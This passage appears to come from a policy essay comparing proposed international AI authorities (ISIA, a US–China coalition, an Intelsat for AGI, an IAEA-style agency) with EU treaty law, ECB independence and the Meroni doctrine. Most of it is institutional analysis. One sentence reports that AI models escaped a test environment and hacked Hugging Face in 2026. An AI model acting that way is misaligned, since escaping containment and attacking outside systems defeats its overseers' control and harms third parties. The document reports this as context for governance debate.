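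Forethought admits that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It considers a UN-led project more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible, and worries about deadlock in the Security Council and concessions to authoritarian governments. It defends the narrower group by arguing that the realistic alternative may be the United States deciding everything. The arrangements would also be provisional. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

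### An IAEA for AI

The idea of copying the IAEA is older than these drafts. In May 2023 The Elders, a group of former political leaders, called for an international AI safety body. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, repeated the call in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul produced only voluntary commitments from governments and companies. Academics, companies, the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres also took up the idea in 2023. Belfield (2024) says none of them offered a substantive proposal at the time, and tries to supply one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

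Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most advanced AI, inspect companies and data centres, and spread access to the technology. It would have a dual mandate like the IAEA's, promoting advanced AI as well as making it safer. ISIA's purpose, by contrast, is to stop AI advancing towards superintelligence.

The agency would grow gradually out of national regulation. Governments' AI safety institutes would test new models and compare their methods, and international summits would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would then check compliance, at first by comparing companies' published policies with their conduct, and later by monitoring chips remotely and visiting data centres. Belfield takes encouragement from the IAEA's history. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors,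 but most countries now accept much more intrusive inspections.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would be less intrusive than Belfield's agency. It would certify that a country regulates AI properly, as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Belfield's agency would examine the companies and data centres themselves.

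Critics of the comparison with the IAEA have made three main objections, and Belfield answers each of them:

- **Countries do not agree on the danger, as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957.** Belfield replies that the leading states already see a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models will produce evidence on how serious it is.
- **AI is software, which inspectors cannot count like uranium.** A finished model is indeed easy to copy. But training one requires enormous data centres, and at many stages of the supply chain for AI chips only one to three companies can do the work.
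- **The IAEA has failed.** Belfield answers that most assessments judge it remarkably successful at developing safeguards and detecting violations.

The answer about data centres holds only if large training runs remain necessary. Belfield acknowledges that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the agency.

Such an agency would have little power over a country that refused inspection. Belfield would therefore back it with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. This is another use of conditionality, and it could make inspection hard to refuse for any country that did not make its own chips. Belfield also explores a partnership similar to Forethought's plan, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together.

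### Supporters and opponents in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Calls for international action were frequent in the weeks before and during the UN General Assembly that September. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked countries to agree on red lines for AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Robinson and Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose surprise inspections are a model for those in the MIRI agreement.

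In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to ban superintelligent AI outright without waiting for another warning. A worldwide ban would need a body to verify it, and both ISIA and the US–China coalition are designs for one.

At the General Assembly, Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Brazil's President Lula called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested that countries pool money and computing power to develop advanced open-source models, according to 정's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026). Macron's project would be an operator, like Intelsat for AGI, but its purpose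 would be nearly the opposite, since it would free other countries from dependence on the United States and China by letting anyone use the models.

In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who leads the Future of Life Institute, mentions a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would not create an authority with the power to stop their companies from training a model. Aguirre called for compulsory licences and a halt to the most dangerous work, but wanted each country to impose them itself.

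The United States was the strongest opponent. President Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The US Department of Justice would watch the technology instead, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Trump gave an economic reason, "I'm not going to stifle growth", though the word "globalist" also suggests a concern with sovereignty. China had not endorsed binding rules either. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that both countries declined to support a call for such rules by the leaders of more than 20 mostly European states. Trump had also dismissed the existential threat from AI as a "hoax", which counts against Belfield's view that the leading states broadly agree about the risks.

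The US–China coalition and Intelsat for AGI could not start without the United States, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Forethought's Intelsat plan might be easier for an American president to accept because Washington would control most decisions, but the plan would still have to stop American companies from training the largest models outside the project. ISIA could in principle begin without the United States, but it would then have no authority over many of the leading developers.

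| Proposal | Regulator or operator | Who votes | Who can remove the head | What the body controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIA | Regulator | All parties in the Conference, with one vote each; 15 countries on the Executive Council | Two-thirds of the Executive Council | Limits on training, monitoring of AI chips, restricted research |
| US–China coalition (Scher and colleagues) | Regulator | The United States and China, plus any country they admit to the Council | The Council, by consensus | The same, plus approval of medium-sized training runs and chip transfers |
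| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Both | Countries, in proportion to their equity | The plan has a board of governors but no head | Its own AGI and data centres, others' training above 10^27 operations, access to models and AI trade |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Regulator that also promotes AI | On the IAEA's model, all members in a conference and some of them on a board | On the IAEA's model, the board would supervise a head with a four-year term | Safety standards, inspections and, with the Secure Chips Agreement, access to advanced chips |

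## How treaties make mandates and officials hard to change

All of these proposals would need an international agreement, and most would fix the body's powers in a treaty. Treaty entrenchment means fixing a body's mandate and independence in a treaty that ordinary legislation cannot change. The rules for amending the treaty, removing officials and withdrawing from the treaty would determine how much future voters could change.

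### The ECB's mandate

Suppose most voters in the euro area wanted the ECB to give employment the same weight as price stability. Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) makes price stability the primary objective, so they would need to amend that treaty. Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union sets out the steps:

1. A government, the European Parliament or the European Commission proposes the change.
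2. The European Council, where national leaders meet, decides by simple majority whether to examine it.
3. A convention that includes members of national parliaments and of the European Parliament discusses the proposal. Leaders can skip this step for small changes if the European Parliament agrees.
4. A conference of all the governments agrees on a text.
5. Every member state ratifies the text under its own constitution, through a vote in parliament or sometimes a referendum.

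A shorter procedure exists for changing the part of the TFEU that covers monetary policy. It leaves out the convention and the conference, but the leaders must still agree unanimously and all 27 EU countries must still approve the change. Six of those countries, including Sweden, do not use the euro, so Sweden's parliament could stop a change that all 21 euro countries wanted.

New Zealand's parliament, by contrast, can rewrite its central bank's mandate with an ordinary law. A Labour-led government added an employment objective in 2018. Labour lost the 2023 election, and the new government removed the objective that year.

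Article 130 TFEU gives the ban on instructions the same protection. The ban covers national central banks as well as the ECB, so a finance minister may not order the country's central bank governor to vote for lower interest rates, and a national parliament cannot pass a law allowing such orders. Kokott (2018), an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, notes in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 19 December 2018* that the ECB's Statute is a protocol to the treaties. EU lawmakers can amend some of its technical articles by ordinary legislation, but not those on the ECB's objective or independence.

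Small doubts about each country add up when every one of them must ratify. If each of the 27 states independently has a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^27, or about 25%. At 99% each, it is about 76%. A two-thirds rule is much easier to meet. If each state had an 80% chance of ratifying, at least 18 of the 27 would do so about 97% of the time, but all 27 would do so only about once in 400 attempts.

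The governments have already agreed on the text, so their decisions tend to go together, whereas the calculation assumes they are independent. If all the states always decided the same way, a 0.95 chance of ratification in each would give the treaty a 95% chance of success rather than 25%. Refusals can also spread. After French and Dutch voters rejected the EU's Constitutional Treaty in 2005, several other governments suspended their own ratifications. Some states are also less likely to ratify than others, and one difficult country can reduce the chance of success more than all the rest combined. If 26 states each have a 0.99 chance of ratifying and one holds a referendum at even odds, the treaty's chance of success is a little over 38%.

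A refusal can also be reversed. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after other governments offered assurances. If every state that refused got one more attempt at the same odds, the 25% chance would rise to 93%. But governments rarely propose amendments they expect to lose, so the number of successful ratifications is a poor measure of how many changes voters wanted and never got.

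### Removing a central bank governor

National authorities appoint the governors of the euro countries' central banks but can dismiss them only on the grounds that apply to Executive Board members, such as serious misconduct. The governor or the ECB can challenge the dismissal before the Court of Justice.

The Court first heard such a challenge after Latvia's anti-corruption office barred central bank governor Ilmārs Rimšēvičs from his duties in February 2018, during a bribery investigation. The office also required him to pay a surety and forbade him to leave the country without permission. Reuters' *Latvia violated EU law in removing ECB policymaker, court rules* reports that the suspension left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings, because Rimšēvičs sat on its Governing Council.

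Rimšēvičs and the ECB both sued. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), the judges treated even a temporary ban on performing his duties as removal from office, because otherwise a government could keep a governor away for years without dismissing him. They accepted that an investigation might justify a suspension, for instance to stop the suspect from obstructing it. Latvia had to show only "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct, not prove guilt. Its written submissions contained no such evidence, and neither did the documents it sent after the Court's President asked for them at the hearing. On 26 February 2019 the Court annulled the ban and left the criminal investigation alone.

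EU judges do not normally annul national decisions, but the Court of Justice annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor, Rimšēvičs. Tridimas and Lonardo's *When can a national measure be annulled by the ECJ?* calls the judgment "bold". The ECB had asked only for a declaration that Latvia had broken the rules, according to De Bandt's *The Court of Justice annuls the suspension of a central bank governor*. The Court went further so that the result would not depend on Latvian authorities. Bloomberg's *ECB Wins Top Court Fight With Latvia Over Ban on Rimsevics* reports that Latvia's general prosecutor said Rimšēvičs could return to work that same day.

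In 2023, four years after Rimšēvičs left the post, a Latvian court sentenced him to six years in prison for taking bribes (Nasz Dziennik, *Łotwa*, 2026). Riga Regional Court upheld the sentence on 1 September 2026 (Daily Baltic, *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case*, 2026). He denies the charges.

The conviction shows that a rule meant to stop a government from inventing a scandal to remove an inconvenient governor can also return a corrupt one to office. It does not show that the Court of Justice was wrong, because Latvia had the chance to produce evidence and did not take it.

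Rimšēvičs was one of 25 members of the Governing Council, so the others could carry on without him. Leaving ISIA's Director-General in place would be more dangerous, because that person would have emergency power over training limits. ISIA's draft allows recall without stated grounds, which would avoid a year of litigation but would also let governments punish a Director-General for reporting that one of them had cheated. Governments could instead allow immediate suspension, require independent judges to review the evidence within days, and have a deputy take over in the meantime.

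### The IAEA's stalled amendment

An amendment to the IAEA's Statute binds every member, including those that opposed it, once the General Conference has passed it by a two-thirds vote and two-thirds of all members have accepted it.

In practice, this has not been much easier than Article 48, although it appears to be. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board of Governors from 35 seats to 43. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances by 12 June 2025, when the amendment needed 120. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70. The number required also rises as countries join. In September 2026 the General Conference approved Timor-Leste as the 182nd member, according to 央视新闻's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请*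 (2026). Once Timor-Leste completes the formalities, the amendment will need 122 acceptances.

Members sent in 41 of the 70 acceptances by the end of 2004 and have sent in only ten since the start of 2015. At the recent pace, the 52 still needed would take about sixty years, even if no other country joined.

No single government can veto the change. The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted it, but France, Britain, Germany and Japan have. A member that does nothing counts the same as one that refuses, and few parliaments have much reason to hurry to approve a change in the Board's size. Some members may also prefer the present Board, but a second amendment from the same day in 1999 suggests that inertia explains much of the delay. That amendment would only replace annual budgets with two-year ones, and the IAEA lists it as not in force either.

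Reaching 122 would not be enough for the amendment to take effect. According to the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, the amendment also requires a list that places every member in a geographical area, and 90% of those voting in both the Board and the General Conference must approve that list. Twelve members belonged to no area in September 2026. Just over a tenth of the voters in either body could block this last step, so the amendment needs near-consensus despite the two-thirds rule.

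Earlier amendments to the IAEA's statute took effect faster. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces two enlargements of the agency's board, which members negotiated in 1960–61 and 1968–70 and which took effect in 1963 and 1973. An amendment of 1984 took about five years to enter into force. An AGI authority that copied the IAEA's amendment rule might find its treaty much easier to correct while it had few members than after most of the world had joined.

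### Withdrawal

A government that cannot change a treaty may still be able to leave it. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries renounce nuclear weapons, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events and give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, but it does not need anyone's permission.

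North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had already served all but the last day of the notice period. The other parties never settled whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. It had left the IAEA separately in 1994, and the agency maintained that the country's safeguards agreement still applied, but this did not get the inspectors back in.

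Withdrawal is much less useful to voters in a small euro country who dislike the ECB's policy. The EU treaties contain no procedure for leaving the euro while staying in the EU, so their country would have to leave the EU as well. The option to leave gives the most bargaining power to the states that can best manage without the institution.

Even three months' notice of withdrawal could be too long for an agreement on AI. The US–China coalition would allow clusters of at most 16 H100 chips outside inspected facilities. A cluster of 16,000 could reach the coalition's ceiling for a training run in less than a day. Inspectors would have to keep control of a departing country's chips until the notice expired, and the other members would have to decide what to do after that.

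Scher and colleagues argue that a halt works only if it covers every country. They expect the coalition either to bring other potential developers into the agreement or to suppress their work enough to remove the threat. Under that approach, a country that left would still be subject to the limits but would lose any say it had.

### Promises to rivals

Governments accept rigid treaties partly because they do not trust one another. When Germany joined the euro, it gave up a currency with a strong record of low inflation. If a majority of governments could have loosened the ECB's mandate afterwards, heavily indebted members might have voted for more inflation. Changing the mandate required unanimity, so Germany could veto any such change.

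The United States and China would have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American government would therefore want assurance that China could not relax the limits after American laboratories had stopped work, and China would want assurance that the next American president could not relax them either.

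Entrenchment provides only part of this assurance. It removes the lawful ways of changing a promise, which matters most to governments that obey their own courts. If a government is willing to break the agreement, or to leave it as North Korea did, only inspections and the threat of sanctions might hold it back. Entrenchment may therefore constrain voters in democracies more than it constrains an authoritarian partner. It also makes mistakes as hard to change as promises, which is a serious drawback in a field where a computation limit can become outdated within a few years.

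### Expiry dates, reviews and interim treaties

Governments can write a treaty so that it needs another decision to last indefinitely. The ways of doing this differ mainly in what happens if the members cannot agree.

If a body's treaty has an expiry date, the body closes unless its members renew the treaty. The treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, expired in 2002 after fifty years. The closure did little harm because other EU institutions took over the work. An AGI authority might have no successor. If its training limit were due to lapse on a known date, developers would prepare for that date, and any government whose consent was needed for renewal could demand concessions.

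If a review conference fails, the treaty stays in force. The IAEA's Statute put the question of a general review on the agenda of the fifth annual conference, and a simple majority can call a review at later ones. Any amendment would still need acceptance by two-thirds of the members. The NPT originally provided for reviews every five years and a decision after 25 years on whether to continue the treaty. In 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons could no longer press the nuclear powers to disarm by threatening to let it expire. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

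Neither device would have helped much with the IAEA's missing acceptances. The main treaty on safety at sea addresses this problem more directly by treating inaction as agreement. Amendments to most of its technical rules take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping, object. This procedure would suit a computation limit that needed frequent changes, but it might bind a country to a new limit that its parliament had never voted on.

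Forethought's draft treaty would be provisional, as Intelsat's first agreement was. A permanent settlement would be due five years after AGI arrived, or in 2045 at the latest. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee, and the appointment is not on its list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably appoint the committee with its 52% of the votes. The country with the most to lose from renegotiation would then have some control over when the five years began.

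The draft also has no fallback if the members miss the deadline. If the provisional rules continued, the United States would keep its majority and have little reason to compromise. If they lapsed, half the project's computing power would still be on American soil. The other founders could still use their shutdown switches, and their shares of the encrypted model if that protection worked. But their bargaining position would be strongest before AGI existed, while the project still needed their chipmaking equipment. Five years is also a long time for provisional rules if AI advances quickly. Forethought considers a scenario in which political leaders take seriously a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within one year. The founders could set a default that the United States would like less, such as equal votes after the deadline, but this might deter it from joining.

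Until then, amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any amendment, and with all the other founders it would have 67%, just enough to pass one. Companies that bought some of the 23% set aside for later buyers would get no votes, so the two-thirds might be calculated from only the remaining 77%. The United States would then hold 67.5% of the votes and could amend the treaty alone. The draft does not specify which total applies. Restoring the main proposal's condition that two-thirds of the founders must also agree would prevent the United States from amending the treaty alone. The draft has no withdrawal clause.

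Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until developers can proceed safely, but they would allow changes to the computation limits once the agreement is in force. With only the United States and China on the Executive Council, those two governments could agree on a new limit within days, and either could block the other from relaxing the old one. Every other country would find the agreement about as hard to change as the ECB's mandate, and would have no vote on ratifying the changes.

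## The Meroni limits on discretion handed to EU agencies

When governments make a treaty hard to amend, they usually let officials settle the details that need frequent changes. ISIA's Director-General, for example, could change the limits on AI training overnight. EU law restricts such arrangements through the Meroni doctrine, which bars giving agencies wide policy discretion.

The Meroni doctrine applies only within the EU, and it restrains institutions that delegate their own powers, not governments that write a treaty. The ECB has wide discretion over interest rates because the EU treaties grant it directly. Governments could write a treaty that gives the head of an AGI authority similar discretion, but they would still face the problem behind the doctrine, that nobody may have to answer for an expert's decision that harms people.

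### A dispute over scrap metal

In the 1950s European steelmakers were short of scrap iron, and imported scrap cost more than scrap from within the European Coal and Steel Community. The Community's executive, the High Authority, wanted to stop local prices from rising to the import price, so it made all steel companies share the extra cost of imports. Suppose local scrap costs 40 a tonne, imported scrap costs 60, and imports make up a quarter of the total. A levy of 5 on every tonne raises enough to refund importers 20 for each tonne they import, so every company pays 45 a tonne.

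Two agencies in Brussels, organised under private law, ran this equalisation scheme and calculated what each company owed. Two medium-sized Italian steel companies, both named Meroni, did not pay. The High Authority issued enforceable demands for the money, and the companies asked the Community's Court of Justice to annul them.

Patrin's *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (2021) reconstructs the dispute from the Court's case file. The companies complained that nobody had explained how the agencies arrived at the sums. They also argued that big steel producers dominated the agencies and that the levy would drive small firms out of business. Setting the levy could decide which companies survived, even though it looked like arithmetic.

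The High Authority first replied that it adopted the agencies' figures "without being able to add anything thereto". If so, the Meroni companies could not contest the calculation, because they could not sue the agencies and the High Authority disclaimed responsibility for the figures. The High Authority later argued instead that the agencies only applied criteria it had set. Patrin suspects that Alberto Trabucchi, a law professor who had joined the High Authority's legal team, prompted the change. The Court paid little attention to the new argument and annulled the demands on 13 June 1958.

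The Court could have annulled the decision simply because the High Authority had given no proper reasons for it. Its Advocate General, Karl Roemer, objected mainly that the scheme deprived companies of legal protection, and would probably have accepted it if they could have challenged the agencies' decisions in court. The judges added an argument that neither side had made. They held that the treaty's balance of power among the Community's institutions protected the companies under their authority. An institution that gave an outside body wide discretion would let that body's choices replace its own, and so transfer its responsibility to a body the treaty had not created to bear it.

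*Meroni v High Authority* (1958) and later case law set these conditions for a lawful delegation:

1. The institution must delegate expressly. Nobody may presume that it has done so.
2. It cannot delegate more power than it has. If it must give reasons and answer to a court, so must whoever exercises the power for it.
3. It may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not the task of reconciling conflicting policy aims.
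4. It must set objective criteria in advance, so that a court can strictly review how the agency uses the power.
5. It must keep real control. The High Authority could refuse to approve the Brussels agencies' decisions, but the Court did not think this was enough.

### Emergency bans on short selling

In *Romano v INAMI* (1981), the Court of Justice appeared to go further than in *Meroni*. A Belgian insurance institute had to convert an Italian pension into Belgian francs, and a commission of national officials had issued a decision on which exchange rate to use. The Court held that the Council could not empower such a commission to adopt acts with the force of law. Many lawyers took this to mean that EU agencies could not make generally binding rules, however narrow their discretion.

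The Court returned to both precedents after the financial crisis. A 2012 regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency, even if national regulators disagreed. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, expecting to buy them later for less. Britain asked the Court to annul ESMA's power, arguing that it gave the agency very wide political discretion.

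Britain lost in January 2014. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014) lists the restrictions that persuaded the judges. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial stability or the orderly functioning of markets had cross-border implications and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consider whether a ban would do disproportionate harm, for instance by making shares harder to trade. It also had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify national regulators, and review any ban at least every three months. The European Commission could specify in more detail what counted as a threat. On *Romano*, the Court pointed out that the current treaty expressly allows agencies to adopt acts of general application.

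ESMA still had to exercise judgement, because two competent economists could disagree about whether falling bank shares threatened financial stability, and the text of the regulation would not settle the question. The Court upheld ESMA's power anyway, and so accepted criteria that narrow an agency's discretion without eliminating it.

Several lawyers thought the Court had conceded too much. Stanley, in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, saw "unequivocal support" in the judgment for an expansive view of the EU's powers. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* criticised the judgment for being brief and not fully engaging with the Advocate General's arguments. A client note published by Mondaq (2014) warned that the EU might transfer more powers to its agencies and limit oversight of them.

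Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) instead emphasizes that the Court had to stress how narrow the power was in order to uphold it. On that reading, the Court might have struck down a power with fewer restrictions.

### The overnight sale of Banco Popular

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that decides what happens to large failing banks in the euro area. It can put a bank into "resolution", for instance by selling it quickly instead of leaving it to ordinary insolvency proceedings. On 6 June 2017 the ECB, which supervises such banks, declared that Spain's Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail. By the next morning the SRB had arranged to sell it to Banco Santander. According to the Single Resolution Board (2017), this protected all depositors, but shareholders lost their entire investment.

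EU lawmakers had designed the procedure with the Meroni doctrine in mind. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes the steps in its summary of *Commission v SRB*:

1. The SRB adopts a resolution scheme and sends it to the Commission immediately.
2. The Commission has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary aspects.
3. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission may instead propose that the Council object, if it doubts that resolution is in the public interest or disagrees with the amount of money from the EU's resolution fund.
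4. If the Commission or the Council objects, the SRB has eight hours to change the scheme as they require. If the Council finds no public interest, however, the bank goes into an orderly winding-up under national law.

Two foundations challenged the SRB's scheme, and in 2022 the EU's General Court accepted that they could. On 18 June 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the challenge should have been directed at the Commission's endorsement, because the scheme had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. The judges held that any other reading would have given the SRB more independent power than the Meroni doctrine permits. Someone with the right to challenge the endorsement could still contest everything in the scheme, because the Commission adopts the SRB's reasoning when it approves the scheme.

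It is unclear how much the Commission really decided. According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017), the Commission received the scheme at 05:13 on 7 June and endorsed it the same day. Only one of the published decision's five short introductory paragraphs gives the Commission's own assessment, which is that it agrees with the scheme and in particular with the SRB's reasons for finding resolution necessary in the public interest. Critics of the Meroni doctrine can call this a fiction in which the experts decide and a politically accountable institution signs.

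The Commission may have known about the case before 05:13, though, because it has a permanent observer at the SRB's meetings who may join the debates and see all the documents. A failing bank also cannot wait weeks for a second opinion while its depositors withdraw their money. And once the Commission has signed, it can no longer legally disown the experts' calculations when somebody challenges them, as the High Authority tried to do in 1957.

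Meroni requires lawmakers to separate policy choices from technical execution, but in 2024 the Court described the two as "inextricably linked" in a resolution scheme. If they cannot be separated, an institution that wants to control the policy has to understand the technical work well enough to disagree with it. Few institutions could do that in a day unless they had already been following the case.

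### Rulings and a new agency since 2025

Moving responsibility to the Commission can leave some people without an admissible challenge. The Russian bank Sberbank challenged both an SRB scheme and the Commission's endorsement of it. In its *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scheme as merely preparatory and found that the endorsement did not directly concern Sberbank, so neither challenge could go ahead. The requirement of direct concern applies to EU acts generally and does not come from Meroni, but knowing which institution is responsible may be little help to a litigant who must meet it.

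In December 2025 the Court decided that the SRB sometimes needs no endorsement. ABLV, a Latvian bank, had become unable to make payments in dollars in February 2018, after the US Treasury proposed to designate it a money-laundering concern. The ECB declared the bank failing, and the SRB decided on the same day that resolution was not necessary in the public interest. ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to make such a decision.

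The judges disagreed, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) explains. To refuse resolution, the SRB only has to find that the legal conditions are not met. It does not have to choose between ways of rescuing the bank or spend any money, so it has less discretion than when it adopts a scheme. The SRB reports that its chair, Dominique Laboureix, welcomed the power to refuse "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

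This allows agencies more discretion, but the distinction behind it is questionable. The Court held that refusing resolution merely ends the SRB's procedure. But ordinary insolvency can be as serious as resolution for a bank's owners and large depositors, and the SRB has to judge the public interest whether it chooses resolution or refuses it.

In the same month, the Court of Justice made another agency easier to hold to account. A man had sought damages from Frontex, the EU's border agency, saying he was the victim of a pushback, in which border authorities force migrants back without examining their cases. The General Court dismissed his claim for lack of conclusive proof. The Court of Justice ruled that plausible initial evidence was enough, because Frontex probably held the relevant records and victims of pushbacks could hardly collect evidence. It also ruled that the General Court had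 to use its own powers to obtain the records. The judges noted that Frontex would otherwise have had immunity in practice.

The EU is still creating agencies that can bind companies directly. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which began work in Frankfurt in 2025, is due to start supervising about 40 financial groups in 2028 and will be able to fine them.

In 2014, 2024 and 2025 the Court found the arrangement before it compatible with the Meroni doctrine, which supports the complaint that the doctrine no longer constrains much. But the judgments alone understate its influence, because lawmakers try to comply with it in advance. The SRB's 24-hour procedure exists largely for that reason. The doctrine has clearly affected who must sign a decision and who must defend it in court. There is much less evidence that it has kept policy choices away from experts, and Patrin calls the distinction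 between discretionary and clearly defined powers "problematic and inflexible".

### The emergency power of ISIA's Director-General

Suppose ISIA's treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations. The Director-General learns of a new method that achieves the same results with a third of the computation. That afternoon, the Director-General lowers the limit to about 3.3 × 10^23 to keep the ban equally strict, and forbids further research on the method.

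The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website meets part of the Meroni test because it expressly grants this power and confines it to training limits, monitored chip clusters and restricted research. The criteria for using the power are much weaker. A change must be time-sensitive and necessary to implement the treaty, in a case where "inaction poses a security risk". The provision sets no maximum for a change and does not require the Director-General to weigh the costs, consult anyone or publish reasons, though these steps would make later review easier. ESMA's emergency power relies on an equally vague idea of a threat but has many more conditions.

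Governments could bring the training limit closer to the Meroni standard by fixing its purpose in the treaty. For example, they could require the Director-General to set the limit at the number of operations needed to match what a run of 10^24 operations would have produced in the year of signing. The Director-General would then only have to estimate how much more efficient training had become. If the evidence suggested it was two to five times more efficient, any limit between 2 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 would be defensible, and a reviewer could reject a cut to 10^22.

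No similar formula exists for research. A ban on work related to the new method might also apply to scientists who use the same mathematics to forecast the weather. Someone would have to decide how much useful science to give up for a given reduction in risk. The Court of Justice does not want agencies to settle that kind of conflict between aims, so this part of the power would probably fail the Meroni test.

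The thirty-day time limit counts in ISIA's favour, since ESMA only has to review its bans every three months. But the provision doesn't stop the Director-General from reissuing the same change on the thirty-first day. A time limit also protects people only if a decision's effects can end when the decision does. A developer can resume a training run that the Director-General has stopped. But if the Director-General raised the limit on training runs by mistake, a developer with a large data centre could finish a bigger run within the thirty days, and the model would still exist after the higher limit lapsed.

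None of ISIA's organs is a court, so a company required to stop a training run would have to persuade a government to take up its case in the Council. The Meroni companies had a better route because they could contest their own bills before independent judges and, in doing so, challenge the scheme's general rules.

The Council's review has gaps too. Ten of its fifteen members make a quorum, so if they fail to reach consensus within 24 hours, six votes could be enough to extend a change that binds every country in the treaty. The Council must accept or reject the change, with no provision for amending it. In 1958, the Court found a power of refusal inadequate for the High Authority. ISIA's Council would be in a somewhat stronger position, because a change lapses without its approval and it can recall the Director-General.

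In 24 hours, Council members could check that the change concerned one of the three permitted subjects, question the Director-General and ask their own specialists whether the evidence was plausible. Some could also test the new method on a small scale, since 1,600 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^22 operations in less than two hours. But the Director-General would first have to share the details of a method that the agency considered too dangerous for anyone to study with as many as fifteen governments. Countries without large data centres would also have to rely on results from countries that had them.

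The draft does not specify when the 24 hours begin. If the Director-General put the change to the Council on the first day, members would have most of a month to reconsider it before it lapsed, but if the Director-General waited until the twenty-ninth, they would have only one day, unless they had already taken it up themselves. The Council could reduce this problem by placing observers in the Technical Secretariat with full access to documents, as the Commission does at the SRB.

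The reasoning in the ABLV case, which treats a decision not to act as a smaller use of power because the agency imposes nothing, would be risky to copy. If the Director-General received a warning about the new method and left the limit unchanged, nobody would lose money that day, and under the ISIA draft there would be no change for the Council to approve. This could still be the most dangerous decision the Director-General ever made. A treaty could require the Director-General to report serious warnings to the Council, with the reasons for not acting on them.

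### A veto for each government

Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China veto emergency changes, which would give both governments much firmer control than most ISIA members would have. An expert's judgement that either government rejected could bind it for no more than thirty days.

The veto would not satisfy the Meroni conditions, however. It is again a power to refuse, and a government could use it without giving reasons or meeting any objective criteria. If a Chinese laboratory had invented the more efficient training method, China could restore the old limit after thirty days, even if every specialist in the Technical Body thought this was dangerous. The United States could do the same if the laboratory were American. The discretion that the Meroni doctrine is meant to keep from experts would pass to whichever government objected, and companies and scientists in other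 countries would have no more chance than before of getting a court to review the result.

A rule closer to EU law would let each government object only on grounds listed in the agreement, and would require the Technical Body to revise its decision within hours to meet the objection. The emergency change would stay in force until the revision. Washington and Beijing might reject this, since a restriction on their own developers could stay in force after they objected. Getting both to sign probably requires, among other things, letting them reject a decision without giving reasons.

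## How the European Central Bank put pressure on elected governments

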